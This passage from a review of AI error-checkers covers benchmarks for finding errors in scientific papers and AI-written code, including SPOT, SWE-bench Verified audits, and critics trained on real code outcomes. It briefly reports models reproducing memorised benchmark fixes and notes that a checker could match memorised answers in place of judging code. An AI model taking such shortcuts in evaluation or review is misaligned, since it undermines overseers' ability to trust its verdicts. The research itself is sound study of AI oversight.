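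Wu and colleagues suggest that some failures are common to both subjects, such as wrong assumptions, missed constraints and skipped steps, while others are specific to one subject, such as applying the wrong formula or confusing two scientific concepts. The scores fit this explanation but do not confirm it, because the paper does not report which kinds of failure the borrowed critiques prevented.

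The experiment also measures solving, not checking. If the same division holds for checking, practice on contest problems should help a checker notice that an engineer ignored a stated limit on a beam's deflection. It would help less with the steel bar, where the checker has to know when Euler's formula no longer applies.

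## Finding errors in scientific papers

Engineering offices rarely publish their mistakes, but scientists often do, through retractions and corrections. Researchers can therefore test checkers on natural errors in finished work. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) used this record to build SPOT, a test with 91 errors in 83 papers from ten fields, which they describe in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*.

### Errors that authors admitted

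Son and colleagues built SPOT from a collection of 14,000 withdrawn preprints and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment anonymously on published research. They used GPT-4o to remove complaints that didn't point to a specific place in a paper, and errors that a reader could find only with outside material, such as the original data. They then kept only recent papers and errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. SPOT therefore leaves out disputed errors and most errors that depend on outside facts.

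| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong equation or proof | 37 |
| Reused or manipulated image | 27 |
| Values that disagree between text, tables and figures | 18 |
| Misused statistics | 4 |
| Wrong or mislabelled material | 3 |
| Missing control or misreported procedure | 2 |

These numbers don't show how common each type of error is in science, because Son and colleagues removed many of the reused images that dominated the collection at first.

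The tested models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The last column gives the share of errors that a model found at least once in four runs.

| General model, prompted as a critic | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Found in four runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21.1 | 6.1 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1 | 3.1 | 25.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 6.0 | 3.0 | 18.6 |
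| GPT-4.1 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 17.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

Son and colleagues report that the models rarely found the same errors again across eight runs, but there was some consistency. By the measure in the last column, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in a single run. If every error had been equally likely to be found in each run, four runs together would have found 56%. They found fewer, so o3 must have repeatedly found some errors and missed others.

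Skill at finding errors in equations did not carry over to images. In four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the reused images. GPT-4.1 found fewer than 5% of the equation errors and 44.4% of the reused images. A journal that used a mathematics test to choose between these models for detecting manipulated images would have picked the worse one.

Some false alarms occurred because a paper left out a calculation. In a materials paper, o3 reported a contradiction between an acid concentration of 0.2 M and an optimum of 0.006 to 0.016 M. The first figure was the acid's concentration before the researchers added it to the mixture, and the second was its concentration in the final mixture, but the paper didn't include the dilution calculation.

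### Newer models and expert-confirmed errors

The best result on SPOT's errors since then comes from Google. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%) in a single attempt. The Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into parts and uses more computation on the harder ones, found 26 (89.7%) with the same model. In one paper, Gemini on its own accepted a false claim about maps between certain mathematical spaces, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

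Jayaram and colleagues list these scores beside o3's 21.1%, but that figure covers all of SPOT, including the images, and comes from a stricter grader. On the 48 errors findable from the text alone, o3's recall was 34.6%. The newer models may also have had help from public withdrawal notices, because the tool can search the web. They don't report how many false alarms accompanied the 26 errors.

The tool's trial at two computer science conferences gives some idea of its value to authors. The trial used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, to review over 4,700 submissions before the deadline, and 857 authors answered a survey. Among respondents, 11.6% at STOC, a theory conference, and 35.4% at ICML, a machine-learning conference, said the tool had found a theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. But only 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML said the feedback was mostly or entirely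 factual.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured false alarms more directly in *To Err Is Human*. They ran a GPT-5 checker on 2,500 published papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, and a second tried to remove false alarms. The researchers then checked all 316 flagged mistakes in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83%).

A precision of 83% is far higher than the 6% that o3 reached on SPOT. GPT-5 is a newer model, but the scoring also differs. SPOT counts any flag that doesn't match a known error as false, even if it is right. Son and colleagues thought that errors beyond the known ones were very unlikely, because experts who reviewed a few papers found only one, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres. The audit, however, suggests that published papers contain many more errors than anyone has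 reported.

The researchers judged 86 of the 263 confirmed errors serious enough to affect the results or mislead a reader, and the rest minor. One of the serious errors was a dataset size given as 30 million pairs when the dataset had about 0.3 million. The checker couldn't search the web, so the correct size must have come from its training. The audit's precision may not apply to papers in general, because the checker had marked at least one flag as serious in each of the 60 papers.

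Experts have confirmed AI-flagged errors elsewhere too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an expert credited an AI reviewer with noticing that a paper reported a physiologically impossible value because its authors had written numbers in the wrong order. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), an AI-assisted review of new mathematics questions flagged 16 possible problems. The question writers revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and three were dropped.

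### Whether the best checker of mathematics is best at papers

Most tests with 2026 models use planted errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Litvak (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026) planted 100 in ten psychology papers. The table shows their results beside the latest Hard2Verify scores for judging every step of contest solutions. The Hard2Verify scores are Balanced F1, while the others are the percentage of planted errors found.

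| Material | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | 83.9 (GPT-5.4) | 73.7 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 69.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Astrophysics papers | 61.3 (GPT-5.5) | 53.3 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 37.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Machine-learning papers | 81.1 (GPT-5.5) | 72.2 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 51.1 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Psychology papers | 56–60 (GPT-5.4) | 59 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 42 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

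Google's model is last in every row. OpenAI's model leads in astrophysics and machine learning, as it does in contest mathematics. In psychology, which has the same models as the first row, OpenAI's ten-point lead disappears. A large difference between checkers again seems to carry over better than a moderate one.

These rankings count only caught errors, so they favour models that comment more. The best system in Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors with 512 comments on the ten papers. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 errors with 227 comments. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right.

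The prompt can matter as much as the model. The table's scores from Zubeldia and colleagues are for models given 978 lines of instructions. When the prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 11.9% of the errors in astrophysics, down from 37.3% with the long prompt, while GPT-5.5 found almost as many with either prompt.

Citation errors, such as reversing a cited paper's conclusion, are another case where checking can depend heavily on outside facts. In astrophysics, the team's own system, which has to read the cited papers, found 46.7% of these errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. One of the others, the coding agent Claude Code, could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. In machine learning, reading the cited papers gave no advantage, probably because the models already knew that literature better.

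### Planted and natural errors

When researchers plant errors, they know exactly where each one is, while withdrawal notices are often vague, as Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FLAWS*. Another advantage, noted in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), is that a checker can't find a planted error by searching online.

Success on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) measured both in a system that answers questions by writing database queries. When the researchers planted errors of the kinds that a language model had to judge, the system withheld 70% to 90% of the answers. It withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced naturally. It also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the correct answers used for comparison, so it may have been barely more likely to withhold a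 natural error than a correct answer.

A test of *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a program that checks scientific manuscripts, shows a similar gap. The program found 67 of 68 planted faults, such as citations of nonexistent references, with no false alarms. But when Claude Sonnet judged the program's top findings on real papers, it rated 14% true and 60% false. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the planted faults tested simple text checks, while most of the false findings came from reference lookups, which the researchers have since improved.

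Planted errors may be easier to find partly because changing a single line leaves the rest of the paper unchanged. If someone changes a beam's bending moment from 45 to 54 kilonewton-metres, the stresses calculated from it will still fit 45. An engineer who had mistakenly arrived at 54 would have used 54 to calculate the stresses. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the database study the researchers reran each altered query and had the model rewrite its answer to match.

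Another reason is that authors have already removed many of the obvious errors from their papers, while someone planting errors may add obvious ones. The errors in Litvak's first set were so basic that the models found nearly all of them. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model found 9 of 12 absurd insertions but only 6 of 12 reversed claims, although with so few errors the difference could easily be due to chance.

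Litvak made the test harder by deleting information. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that it was missing. As with the beam's unstated assumption, the omission left no false statement in the text.

Planted errors can also be harder to find than natural ones. Xi and colleagues planted errors that undermine a paper's main claims and filtered out the trivial ones. GPT-5 found 39.1% of them when allowed ten guesses per paper, whereas Bianchi and colleagues' GPT-5 checker caught 60% of the errors they planted in their own papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the natural proof errors from SPOT, but between 2.4% and 62.2% of the mathematical errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted, depending on the field and the prompt. Some of these planted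 errors were minor, such as a wrong sign on a small term, while the SPOT errors were serious enough for authors to correct or withdraw the paper. Somebody had already found the SPOT errors, so errors that nobody has noticed may be harder to find than those.

### How many alarms are right when errors are rare

Suppose a checker catches 80% of flawed items and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 items when 65% are flawed, as in ProcessBench, and when 2% are.

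| | 65% flawed | 2% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items | 650 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 520 | 16 |
| False alarms | 35 | 98 |
| Alarms that are right | 94% | 14% |

In general, if b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

br / (br + (1 − b)f).

If a reviewer needs half an hour to follow up each alarm, the first set takes about 32 minutes per error found and the second takes over three and a half hours. In the second set, the checker still misses four of the 20. If six out of seven alarms are false, the reviewer may also start dismissing them without checking them properly.

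When errors are rare, reducing false alarms improves the reliability of a checker's flags more than catching more errors does. If 2% of the items checked contain errors, a checker that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the correct items will be right in about 14% of its flags. Catching every error would raise that share only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 62%.

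Having a second checker recheck only the first one's alarms removes some false alarms but also loses some real errors. If the second checker has the same error rates as the first and makes independent mistakes, 57% of the remaining alarms will be right, but the pair will catch only about 13 of the 20 errors. Pooling the alarms from several checkers catches more errors but also adds false alarms. In Litvak's test, all the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, but a reviewer would have had to read all their comments. Jayaram and colleagues give an example in which ten runs produce 100 possible problems, only one of them critical.

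*PremiseCheck* (2026) tests a method for finding factual errors in comments from real peer reviews, using a set in which 4.8% of the comments contain one. Among the 5% of comments that the method ranked most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common as in a random selection, so only about 10% to 14% of the flagged comments contained an error. GPT-5.5, asked to judge each comment as a whole, did little better than random selection, even though its AUC was similar to the method's.

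### Steps, pages and papers

The base rate of errors depends on whether the checker judges pages or statements. Take a 20-page paper with 400 statements to check and four errors, each on a different page. Errors appear on 20% of the pages but in only 1% of the statements. Suppose the checker flags 80% of flawed items and 10% of sound ones. If it judges pages, two-thirds of its alarms will be right. If it judges statements, only about 7% will be, and the reviewer will face about 40 false alarms.

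An alarm about a whole paper may give the reviewer almost no information. The GPT-5 checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers that Bianchi and colleagues audited. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), Gemma 3 27B, an open model, flagged "clear errors" in almost every article. Even if such alarms are usually correct, they don't help an editor decide which papers to investigate. Alarms are more informative when the search is restricted to serious mistakes. The GPT-5 checker flagged possible serious mistakes in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on where they had appeared.

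Precision was high in the audit but only 14% in the calculation because the audit counted small mistakes, which are common in papers. The calculation assumed an editor looking only for errors that invalidate a result, which are much rarer.

Zubeldia and colleagues report "false-positive rates" below 10% for most systems, by which they mean the share of a system's flags that are false, not the false-alarm rate. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of these flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general problems. Some of this difference may be due to how the flags were checked, since a computer-algebra module checked the mathematical ones and a panel of language models checked the general ones.

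In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts because of a sign error, less than a day after posting them in a collection of 722 produced by an internal model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. An elementary error can survive in advanced work. The three withdrawals don't give an error rate for the collection, since nobody could have checked all the other manuscripts in a day. Counting errors also gives a different result from counting unsound manuscripts, because one wrong sign made three manuscripts unsound. A checker that read only the two dependent manuscripts might have found every step valid, and would have needed to read the first one to find the error.

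## Judging code changes in real projects

Software projects often have automatic tests, and they record which changes were accepted. Researchers can therefore judge a change both by whether it passes the tests, which is like matching an answer key, and by whether the project's maintainers want it.

Suppose a structural-design program always divides by 12 when it calculates a beam's bending moment, and a user reports wrong results for beams whose ends turn freely. An AI agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, writes a fix and submits it as a pull request (a proposed change to the project). A test runs the program on the six-metre beam and gets the expected 45 kilonewton-metres, so the fix passes. A maintainer may still refuse to merge it because the agent left the same mistake in the function that prints the summary, or duplicated 40 lines of existing code.

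### Whether maintainers would merge what passes

The best-known benchmark for such fixes is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported by users of 12 open-source Python projects. A fix counts as working if it passes hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

METR, which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 AI-written fixes, 265 of which had passed the tests (METR, 2026). The fixes came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Judging by METR's averages, the maintainers would have merged about 37% of the fixes that passed.

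Maintainers don't always agree with one another's decisions, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged. The maintainers approved 68% of these. They approved the AI fixes at about 55% of that rate, so METR concludes that roughly half of the AI fixes would not be merged. With only 47 human changes, the 68% figure could be off by about 13 points either way.

A checker that predicted test results perfectly would have approved all 265 fixes, but the maintainers would have rejected more than three in five. Their reasons included poor style, breaking other code and not solving the reported problem. Tests can also miss differences between models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 had almost the same number of passing fixes (61 and 60), but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

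The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

A fixed set of rules can capture some of what maintainers want. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, for which maintainers wrote detailed criteria for tasks in their own projects. A change that fails any "blocker" criterion gets zero. One task is to add a function that prints every warning message. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output is identical, so no test of it could reveal the problem. But if someone later sends warnings to a different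 place, only the first line will go there, and the change fails a blocker.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds criteria for thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. A checker would have to search the rest of the project to notice that a fix was incomplete. Under the new tasks and criteria, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and the score of Kimi K3, an open model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The ranking of the eight models listed for both versions changed less (Spearman correlation of about 0.83). These models were writing code rather than checking it, and language models graded some of the criteria.

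A merged change can still be wrong. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, partly because reviewers kept finding subtle faults in the original. One merged change contained a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

### Faults in the tests

SWE-bench Verified also became less reliable as a measure of whether code works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had a serious fault in the tests or the description.

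In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the description, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour missing from the description. For instance, one description is about a single missing root in a function that solves modular equations, but the tests also cover two other bug reports.

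These faults affect at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, even if all the unaudited ones are sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated 5% to 10%. METR's maintainers looked at 31 fixes that had failed the tests and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix for only one of 27 problems. But OpenAI deliberately audited problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are more likely.

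Models had also seen some of the answers. With prompting, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of original fixes or problem descriptions. A model used as a checker on these problems could also benefit, by comparing a change with a memorized fix instead of judging it on its merits.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others are so loose that an incomplete fix can pass. In 9.4% of all tasks, looseness was the fault engineers chose most often, while the figure from a review by AI agents was 4.1%. A checker trained on the results of these tests would learn to reject some correct changes and accept some incomplete ones.

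### Learning from what users keep

One alternative is to train a checker on what happened to the code in use. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, tried this with 38,241 conversations between users and coding agents. They split the conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's report that it has finished.

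They used two signs of success. One is whether the project merged the pull request that a segment contributed to. This is a crude measure, because every segment behind a merged pull request counts as a success, even if someone later replaced all its code. The other is code survival, the share of a segment's code that remains in the final merged change:

survival(s) = Σ lines_in_final(c) / Σ lines_total(c)

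Both sums count added and modified lines across the commits c (saved sets of changes) that came from segment s. If a segment produced an 80-line commit with 60 lines remaining and a 20-line commit with 10 remaining, its survival is (60 + 10)/(80 + 20) = 0.7.

Survival has its own flaws as a measure. The formula doesn't count lines that the agent should have written but didn't. In the beam program, a fix that corrects only one of the two functions could still have a survival of 1. Good code can also score 0 because the user changed their mind about the feature.

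Only 4% of the segments had a survival label and 6% had a merge label. To make use of the rest, Wang and colleagues had o3 label each segment for up to 24 features. Thirteen describe the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or adding things nobody asked for. Nine describe the user's reply, including its tone and whether the user corrected the agent or asked it to undo its work. The other two record technical failures, such as a network outage.

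The team then trained several versions of a checker from Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025. They call it a critic, but it gives scores rather than written criticism, so it is closer to an outcome reward model (ORM). They trained one version only on 4,238 agent runs on SWE-Gym, a collection of test-graded repository problems similar to SWE-bench. They trained the others on real segments as well.

The table shows how well each version predicted the outcomes of unseen real segments. The last column shows how often each version picked a working fix from eight attempts at a SWE-bench problem, across 148 problems where some attempts passed and others failed.

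| Outcome predicted | Training | AUC | F1 | Best of 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Benchmark runs only | 0.48 | 0.85 | 45.6 |
| Merging | With real outcomes | 0.64 | 0.86 | 57.1 |
| Merging | With real outcomes and features | 0.58 | 0.86 | 72.1 |
| Survival | Benchmark runs only | 0.45 | 0.70 | 45.6 |
| Survival | With real outcomes | 0.65 | 0.70 | 63.6 |
| Survival | With features, exact share as target | 0.51 | 0.70 | 45.6 |
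| Survival | With features, success if at least half survives | 0.54 | 0.70 | 72.1 |
| Survival | With features, success only if all survives | 0.69 | 0.71 | 73.8 |
| – | Random choice | 0.50 | – | 57.9 |

The checker trained only on benchmark runs was no better than guessing at predicting either outcome. Training on real data helped, but it wasn't enough by itself, since two of the survival versions trained with it barely beat chance. Even at the best AUC, 0.69, the checker would score a failed segment above a successful one nearly a third of the time.

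### An F1 of 0.85 without any skill

The benchmark-trained checker has an F1 of 0.85 for merging, which looks respectable beside an AUC of 0.48. Both figures are correct. About 75% of the test segments belonged to merged pull requests, and F1 here treats merging as the positive class. Take 100 segments, 75 of them merged. A checker that predicts success for all 100 has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.75, so

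F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 1 / (0.75 + 1) = 0.86.

The paper reports a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1.00 for this checker, so the checker predicted success for nearly everything. Its AUC was 0.48, which means its scores didn't separate merged segments from unmerged ones.

For survival, the best checker's F1 was only 0.01 above the worst one's, although their AUCs were 0.69 and 0.45. The Balanced F1 from Hard2Verify would be close to zero for a checker that approves nearly everything. A team that wants warnings about bad changes should treat failure as the positive class, or at least compare any F1 with that of a checker that approves everything.

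### Whether the benchmark training is to blame

Wang and colleagues conclude that checkers trained on benchmarks do not transfer to real use. But the benchmark-trained checker also did badly on SWE-bench itself, where it picked a working fix 45.6% of the time, 12 points below random choice (last column of the table). It had little skill to transfer, so its failure on real segments may be partly due to poor training.

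Its results on SWE-bench weren't all bad, though. Its AUC was 0.59. When a program accepted the first attempt that scored above 0.5, it beat random choice by 12.9 points. It also did 3.9 points better than chance when choosing among four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 8.8 points worse among four by Claude Opus 4.5. Perhaps it learned to recognize habits that happen to go with success in some models' code but not in others'.

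The version trained on real survival outcomes had 4,266 real segments in addition to the 4,238 benchmark runs. Roughly doubling the labels this way raised its AUC on real segments from 0.45 to 0.65 and its success rate on SWE-bench from 45.6% to 63.6%. The improvement on SWE-bench suggests that the first checker was undertrained, while the larger relative change on real segments suggests that the kind of data also mattered. Adding the same number of new benchmark runs instead would help separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its kind.

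The versions trained to predict merging give clearer evidence that a model can improve at one skill without improving at the other. Training on real outcomes alone produced an AUC of 0.64 on real segments but no advantage over random choice on SWE-bench. Adding the features raised the success rate on SWE-bench by 15 points but lowered the AUC to 0.58.

Among the five survival versions, those that chose better fixes on SWE-bench mostly predicted real outcomes better too, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87. The correlation falls to 0.45 when the versions are ranked by their AUC on SWE-bench instead. The result therefore depends heavily on the SWE-bench measure used, and five versions of one small model can't establish that rankings on SWE-bench carry over to real projects.

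Wang and colleagues also examined which agent behaviours were associated with failure. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent showed each behaviour.

| Behaviour | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the work unfinished | −21 | −21 | +1 |
| Tested too little | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Repeated a failed action | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| Misunderstood the request | −25 | −16 | −5 |

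Leaving work unfinished was one of the clearest signs of failure on the benchmarks, but in real use it made almost no difference to whether code survived. A benchmark run ends after one request, but a user can ask the agent to finish the work in the next segment, and the lines from the first segment may all survive. The difference therefore reflects how people work with agents and how the survival measure counts lines, as well as what people consider good code.

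The checker was also limited to about 64,000 tokens (pieces of words) and dropped the beginning of anything longer. More than a tenth of the real segments exceeded that limit, so the checker may have judged some of them without the user's request.

None of this evidence tests training on contests. SWE-bench and SWE-Gym use problems from real repositories, which are much closer to everyday work than contest problems are. The subject stayed the same, and what changed was mainly the standard of success and the presence of a user. A checker trained on contest mathematics would also have to handle a new subject. General models gave near-perfect verdicts on short Python programs in *FindTheFlaws*, but those verdicts concern only whether a program works, so they don't settle the question either. A large model of late 2026 might be much better than this small one at predicting whether a change will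 be merged or survive, but it would still need a way to learn what a particular project's maintainers want.

### Critics that helped outside their training

Some training on code does seem to carry over. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small critics to advise larger coding agents. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads what the agent has done, looks for 12 kinds of error, and gives a sentence or two of general guidance. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the critics' training feedback.

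The critic based on Qwen3-8B, another small model from 2025, trained only on agents working in Python. Gandhi and colleagues then used it on 300 problems in nine other programming languages. With its advice, one agent's success rate rose from 9.7% to 11.7% and another's from 1.3% to 3.3%. (The paper's introduction gives gains of 2.6 to 3.6 points in seven languages, but the detailed results attach those gains to a test of transfer between agents, in Python.)

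A two-point gain means each agent solved about six more problems, which could be due to chance. In Python, the same critic added about five points and an untrained version added about one, so most of that gain came from training. The test in other languages did not compare the critic with an untrained version. The critic's prompt also reminded agents to submit their work before they ran out of steps, which could help in any language.

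Transfer between languages is plausible because many of the errors have little to do with the language. In one Python task, an agent kept running an editing command that inserted the same method several times. The critic pointed out the repetition and told it to rewrite the file in a different way, which solved the problem. An agent stuck like this in Java would need much the same advice. A critic trained only on Python would probably find it harder to notice a misuse of Java's own rules, though.

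How much a critic helps an agent is also an uncertain measure of how well the critic finds errors. When Gandhi and colleagues let Opus 4.6, as the critic, give detailed advice, the agent solved 32 of 50 problems, compared with 22 when the advice was general. But in 23 of the 50, the agent had copied more than 30% of the lines in its final fix from the critic, so Opus was partly solving the problems rather than criticising the agent's work.

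An earlier project trained a critic on code and then used it on other kinds of work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes this critic, CriticGPT, which OpenAI built to help people judge code written by ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, trainers inserted bugs into the code by hand and wrote feedback as if they had just discovered them. The critics learned from many such examples and from people's comparisons of different critiques.

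The training carried over from planted bugs to natural ones. On code with natural errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues also ran the critics on ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". The critics found hundreds of errors, although most of the tasks did not involve code. This is a promising sign of transfer, but we can't tell from this count how many false alarms the critics raised, or how many of the errors the underlying model could have found without the training. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone, and found about as many real bugs.

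Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI designed CriticGPT for simpler tasks and that it was unsuitable for deployment. Its successor, a reviewer based on OpenAI's 2025 coding models, can search the whole project and run the code. In the team's tests, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms with these abilities than when it saw only the changed lines.

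The reviewer also needs a different balance of errors from a checker used in training. An oversensitive checker can be acceptable when a program reads its verdicts, but developers stop reading a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that a comment is worth making only if its expected value is positive:

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

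Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm takes another ten minutes in lost concentration. A comment then saves an average of 60p − 10 − 10(1 − p) = 70p − 20 minutes, where p is the probability that it is right, so it is worth making if p is above about 29%. If errors are so rare that only 14% of alarms are right, as in the earlier example with a 2% base rate, each comment wastes about ten minutes on average.

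Trębacz and colleagues report that 52.7% of the reviewer's comments at OpenAI led the author to change the code. The rate was 46% for comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent and 53% for comments on changes written by people. These figures come from real work, but they measure whether authors acted on a comment, not whether it was right. An author can follow bad advice or ignore a real bug, and the figures leave out every bug the reviewer did not comment on.
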